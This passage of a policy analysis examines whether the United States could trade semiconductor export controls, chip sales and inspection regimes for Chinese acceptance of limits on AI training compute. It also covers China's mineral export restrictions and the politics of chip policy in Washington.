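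Chinese companies may want the controls lifted more than their government does. They need to train models next year, and a server with Blackwell chips sells for more than 20 million yuan on the unofficial market. ByteDance or DeepSeek might prefer Blackwell chips now to a promise of better Chinese ones in 2030. China's import limits suggest that Beijing is willing to overrule the companies, at least in part.

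Which controls the United States lifts would affect what China wants from a compute threshold. If Washington sold it finished chips, China could train larger models for a few years but would depend on more sales to keep up. If Washington allowed exports of memory and chipmaking equipment, the largest training run China could carry out would keep growing even if relations later worsened, so a low training limit would restrict it more each year.

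### China's minerals and AI technology

China's strongest means of pressure is its control of materials that American industry can't quickly replace. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, weapons and electronics. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export several of them. The think tank CSIS found that American imports of the affected compounds and metals averaged 76.8 tonnes a month before the restrictions and 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026. Imports were about 75% lower despite a truce that was supposed to restore the supply, so Beijing can apply pressure without formally breaking a promise.

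China also announced a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM. Manufacturers use these metals in chips, infrared optics and ammunition. After the Busan summit, Beijing suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, when it would resume unless Beijing extended the suspension.

On 24 November, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of some dual-use export controls until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stays in place. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But it may have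 been more routine, since analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) note that it roughly matches the trade truce, which the two governments had also extended by two months. The previous suspension lasted a year, so Beijing can now reconsider much sooner.

China's planned controls on AI technology are a weaker threat. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The restrictions would cover installing a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies could get simplified licences for open-source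 releases. The ministry took comments until 15 November.

American developers lead in most of these technologies, so losing access to Chinese ones would not hurt them much. The draft seems intended more to keep Chinese advances at home, and the ministry also cited the danger of AI that writes malicious software by itself. In the summer, officials asked companies whether to go further and stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). That would hurt Chinese chip designers first, so it would be a poor way to put pressure on Washington.

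### The response to the November rule

Beijing objected to the American rule on remote access the day after its release. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation.

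Both ministries accused Washington of going against what Trump and Xi had agreed. They may have meant an unwritten bargain behind the truce. *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that under this bargain Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. American officials, in turn, complain that the magnets arrive too slowly. If this bargain exists, China is already trading minerals for a freeze on new chip controls, while the existing controls stay in place.

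By early December China did not appear to have taken any specific countermeasure against the November rule, though it had responded quickly to earlier American curbs. On 5 August, six days after complaining about those curbs, it tightened export controls on drones, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on its countermeasure list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

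China's restraint in November doesn't show that it accepts the rule. Xi was hosting Trump that week, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. The truce runs until 10 January and the suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence. Beijing can wait to see whether Washington softens the rule and still bring back the minerals ban before those data centres have to stop.

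## Could Washington use chip controls to win China's agreement?

If Washington wanted China to accept a limit on AI training, it could keep its chip controls and seek cooperation on safety anyway, threaten to tighten them, relax them in return for limits, or join China in a treaty that applies the controls to non-members. Beijing has not named a threshold, so the ones in the table are inferences from China's interests.

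| Strategy | What China receives | What China gives up | Threshold it could accept | How either side could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the controls, cooperate on safety | Incident warnings, perhaps an American slowdown | Almost nothing | One above its own ceiling | American developers keep training in secret |
| Threaten tighter controls | The access to chips it has now | Runs above the threshold | About 10^26 FLOP, lower if it believes the threat | China trains in secret, or Washington tightens anyway |
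| Offer chips for limits and inspection | American chips under monitoring | Large runs, and secrecy about its chips | About 10^26 FLOP, higher as chips arrive | China keeps the chips and resumes training, or Washington stops deliveries |
| Supply members, deny outsiders | Chips and joint control of the treaty | Frontier training and much research | 10^24 FLOP, if it fears a catastrophe | Either side hides chips |

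### Keep the controls and cooperate on safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out this strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that Beijing attacked as containment. He proposes that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described the last step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new incident channel between the US and Chinese governments. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also backs three export-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

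The controls matter to this plan because they determine how long American companies can slow down without losing their lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's rule that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Tighter controls should lengthen that lead, but perhaps not by much. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 to 12. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, that doubling would add about 3.6 months to the present lead of about seven months, for a total of less than a year. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two". Unless action against distillation adds a good deal more, the plan also depends on China slowing down.

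China has little reason to agree under these terms. Like a high threshold, an American slowdown would stop only American training runs, and China would get it without signing anything. Beijing might doubt the slowdown was real, because the evaluators Amodei has in mind are groups such as METR, an American nonprofit. But it would lose nothing by waiting to find out.

*America First*, a blog post from August, suggests that Washington may not need China's agreement. If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American models, slowing those models would slow both countries. The author calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on public American models. The post also suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by slowing their releases more than their internal work. But that would do little about accidents inside the laboratories,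 which were one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

### Threaten tighter controls

Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject permanent second place. They conclude that Washington should offer a mutual slowdown and be prepared to threaten "throttling" if China refuses, an approach they describe in their subtitle as "trade throttling for pacing". By agreeing, China would avoid throttling that Washington has not yet imposed.

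Rhodium's scenarios roughly indicate how large that punishment could be. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, strict enforcement would leave China in 2030 with about 3.4 times less compute, relative to the United States, than letting its companies rent from American cloud providers would. If production grows fast, as Huawei forecasts, the difference is only about 1.7 times, so leaders who trust those forecasts will not find the threat very frightening.

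If China's leaders believed the threat, it could change which thresholds they would accept. In the simple scoring used earlier, where a factor of ten in capability counts the same as a factor of ten in the American lead, China was indifferent between a 10^25 threshold and none. If tighter chip controls cut its largest run to 6 × 10^25 FLOP while the American ceiling stayed at 10^27, a 10^25 threshold would remove a 17-fold American lead and reduce China's largest run by a factor of six, for a score of about +0.5. The score for MIRI's 10^24 threshold would rise from −1 to about −0.5.

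Chip controls can win China's agreement only if Beijing believes that Washington will tighten them if China refuses and hold off if China agrees. Beijing has reason to doubt both. Washington carried out part of the threat with its November rule on remote access, before anyone had offered China a deal. Yet in 2025 the administration refrained from new export controls over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade détente, according to *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Rhodium expects more of this wavering because Chinese retaliation is a constant worry and influence in the White House shifts quickly.

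Throttling might also create no pressure inside China. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that scarcity makes Chinese companies more dependent on the government and so more willing to serve its priorities. If so, DeepSeek and Alibaba would be unlikely to lobby Beijing for a deal. Sun seems right about motives, but motivation doesn't enable a company to make the high-bandwidth memory it lacks.

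Lifland wants the United States to pause before it negotiates, and to work to slow China down only if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race. This gives up some leverage at the start, but it makes it easier for Beijing to believe that a limit is the goal and restriction the fallback. That is hard to believe today because Washington imposed the controls without ever proposing a limit.

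### Offer chips for limits and inspection

The AI Futures Project's Plan A covers the inspection side of such a bargain. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary from July, describes a joint American and Chinese regime that would track 98.5% of chips in audited data centres called "whitesites". Developing the verification technology would take one to two years. The plan assumes that about ten years remain before countries can build up untrackable computing power.

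If inspectors missed 1.5% of the chips in each country, the United States could hide a training run almost eight times as large as China could. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, and 1.5% of those is 27,000, enough for about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days at 40% utilisation. Inspectors could therefore just about enforce a 10^26 FLOP threshold on China. The United States has roughly 14 million, and 1.5% of those is 210,000, enough for 7 × 10^26 FLOP under the same assumptions. Beijing would have good grounds to ask for the same absolute limit on missed chips in both countries, which would require stricter inspection of American sites than Chinese ones.

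Washington would need a way to decide how many chips to offer. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes selling only chips that match the best ones China mass-produces, and capping the number so that total American compute stays eight or nine times China's. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a ratio of ten to one, with sales stopping whenever it falls below that. Neither proposal includes a limit on Chinese training, but a ratio is easy to bargain over. If the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, moving from ten to one to eight to one raises China's allowance from 3 million to 3.75 million.

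How many chips China could then buy depends on how many it already has. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current ratio between 9 and 12 to 1. At 12 to 1, China has 2.5 million H100-equivalents and could buy another 1.25 million. If it has 3.7 million, as ChinaTalk's total plus Huawei's 2026 output suggests, it could buy 50,000. Such disagreement is fairly common. For Huawei's 2025 production, the Trump administration estimated 200,000 chips and the research firm SemiAnalysis about 800,000. An error would also have lasting effects, because chips already sold would keep working for years after the estimate is corrected.

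### The commitment problem

Even if the two governments agreed on a number of chips and a threshold, one of them would have to act first. If Washington delivered the chips first, it could not recall them, and a Chinese developer could resume training above the threshold at any time. If China stopped that training first, Washington could benefit from the pause and still withhold the chips. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because both sides might prefer the deal to no deal, but neither can bind itself to carry out its part later.

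Giving China chips in exchange for its agreement would also weaken its interest in the deal. A 10^26 threshold suits China while it is short of chips but hurts it once it has plenty, so each delivery gives Beijing more reason to regret accepting the limit. Washington could raise the threshold as chips arrive, but it would then get less safety in return.

Washington could also offer something that adds little to the maximum compute available to China. A hundred thousand H200s could perform 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, while the same number of slower H20s could perform about 5 × 10^25. Rented compute is safer still, since the operator can switch it off. But Beijing values these options least. It would rather have memory, design software and chipmaking machines, which Washington would hesitate to provide because they build an industry that would survive the end of the agreement.

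American promises are also hard to trust. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, argues that since the move to case-by-case review in January, every chip export has been negotiated rather than decided by clear rules. She argues that the administration has hollowed out the agencies that make formal regulations because commitments made that way are hard to trade away, and it wants to stay free to make deals. That freedom makes a promise of future deliveries worth less to Beijing. Writing the promise into a regulation would help only somewhat, because the regulation might not be enforced. Bauerle Danzman points to a rule against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars, which has not been repealed, although the government has lost much of its capacity to enforce it.

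A US deal with China could also lead allies to relax their own export controls. Chinese customers account for nearly 30% of sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese would keep giving up such sales while Washington makes its own deals. If they relaxed their controls after a US deal that later collapsed, Washington could restore its own controls but might not be able to get them to restore theirs.

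### Releasing chips in batches

The usual answer to a commitment problem is to split the exchange into small steps, so that neither side can lose much at once. For example, China could accept a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and open its large data centres to inspectors, while the United States released 480,000 H200s over two years in quarterly batches of 60,000. The United States would release each batch only after inspectors had accounted for the earlier chips and found no run above the threshold.

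The table shows the worst case, in which China gathers every delivered chip at its largest known site and secretly starts a run ten times the legal size. The site holds 130,000 H100-equivalents, and the table assumes 40% utilisation.

| Batches delivered | H100-equivalents at the site | Time to finish a 10^27 FLOP run | Chips China would forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130,000 | 225 days | 480,000 |
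| 2 | 250,000 | 117 days | 360,000 |
| 4 | 370,000 | 79 days | 240,000 |
| 6 | 490,000 | 60 days | 120,000 |
| 8 | 610,000 | 48 days | 0 |

At first, an inspection every 90 days would catch the run well before it finished. After the fourth batch it might not, so inspections would have to become monthly. By the end, even a monthly inspection could leave as little as 18 days to respond. Moving that many chips and finding the electricity for them would be hard to hide, so the real response time is probably longer. Still, as deliveries continued, China would become able to cheat faster and would have fewer undelivered chips to lose.

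Washington could deal with this by continuing to supply 60,000 chips a quarter for as long as China complied, with no last batch. China would then always risk losing the next year's 240,000 chips. That would be a serious penalty in 2026, when it would equal 27% of Huawei's expected output. But it would be 2% or less of Huawei's 2030 output in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, so this kind of leverage may last only a few years.

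China also takes a risk in this exchange. If the deliveries stop, it can resume training, but American inspectors will still know where its chips are.

The concession appears modest compared with what Washington has already approved. The whole exchange involves fewer chips than the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, for which the United States asked no limit on training. That stockpile also suggests that Beijing might not accept H200s in exchange for its agreement, and that a serious offer would have to include Blackwell chips or memory.

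### Share chips with members and deny them to outsiders

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would stop using chip controls against each other and jointly apply them to everyone else. Scher and colleagues argue that both would want to because, by their estimate, an American pause alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause without global enforcement would last a couple of years before someone elsewhere did. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out could face sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary the coalition would disrupt their projects.

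China would thus go from being the target of the controls to jointly running them. That would be a real gain in status, and it would address the complaint about permanent second place better than a shipment of H200s would. But the draft only partly supports this idea, because Washington could still veto transfers of chipmaking equipment. By signing, China would get finished chips, kept in monitored buildings, but would still lack the means to make better ones.

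If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, Washington can sell China chips with less worry, since their main legal use would be running existing models. But the threshold is low enough that a single batch of 60,000 H200s could exceed it in about twelve hours. Periodic inspection would be useless against a run that short, and releasing chips in batches would not help. Monitoring would have to be continuous, as the draft requires, and working before the first delivery.

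### Objections to trading the controls

Some critics think the controls have already made China distrust any American offer. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw an attempt at containment in both American camps, the one that wants AI to slow down and the one that rejects a moratorium. Bauschard worries that a large American lead could convince Beijing it has little time left to act, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI projects, before the advantage became permanent. This risk is speculative, but it weighs most against threats, because they work by making China's future without a deal look worse. Washington could answer the charge of containment by proposing a limit that binds American developers at least as tightly as Chinese ones.

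The most common objection in Washington is that any concession wastes the American lead. Anthropic argues that the main task is to avoid squandering that lead. Chhabra (2025), who helped design the Biden administration's controls and now works for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. CNAS (2025) said the H200 decision directly contradicted the goal of technological preeminence, and it dismissed the hope that China would stay "hooked" on American technology.

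These arguments are strong against selling chips only for money. They are weaker against exchanging chips for verified limits, because a lead is valuable partly for the extra time it gives, and a mutual limit can also give time. But CNAS's point about dependence is a problem for the exchange too. If China won't stay dependent on US chips, threatening to stop deliveries will not hold it to a promise for long.

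Others complain that Washington is using its leverage for the wrong things. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes "a lot of giving by Washington and tough responses from Beijing", and counts chip sales as part of the giving. Once chips are in China, a control that Washington gave up for a tariff deal cannot also win a training limit. But Washington can still stop issuing licences for further sales, and the November rule created a new restriction that it could, in principle, trade away. The more lasting damage may be to what Beijing is willing to offer. It has learned that it can get American chips by paying a fee, and relief from new controls by releasing minerals, which gives it less reason to accept inspectors in return for the same things.

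### Are the controls negotiable in American politics?

The Biden administration opposed using chip controls as a bargaining tool. Jake Sullivan, its national security adviser, told The Wire China that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". The same article reports that the Trump administration has bargained over them in trade talks. Many outside government still agree with Sullivan. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, recommends banning all sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese entities. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (Jenkins, 2026) argues that export controls exist to protect strategic advantages, even when that means losing business.

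The technology companies are divided. In March 2025 OpenAI told the administration it supported "strict export controls" on China. By October 2026 it had stopped pushing for them, according to congressional aides and lobbyists who spoke to Politico (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). One aide called its position "a bit more fuzzy", and a lobbyist said there was no appetite to challenge the president. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stay quiet. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in it in February and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio. This does not show that OpenAI would support trading the controls for a safety agreement. Anthropic, by contrast, left a large trade group in September because the group was trying to soften the chip bills.

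Since then the hawks have gained influence. Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Jensen Huang, who had negotiated chip sales with Trump in person, resigned from Nvidia during the Megaspeed scandal, and the Treasury and the National Security Council took over writing chip policy for the November rule. Rhodium still expects a muddled path between deal-making and strict enforcement.

In Washington, the doves would sell chips to China for revenue and influence, while the hawks would withhold them to stay ahead. Neither camp appears to want what a threshold would require. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, it would keep Blackwell chips out of any bargain over a threshold for at least eighteen months.
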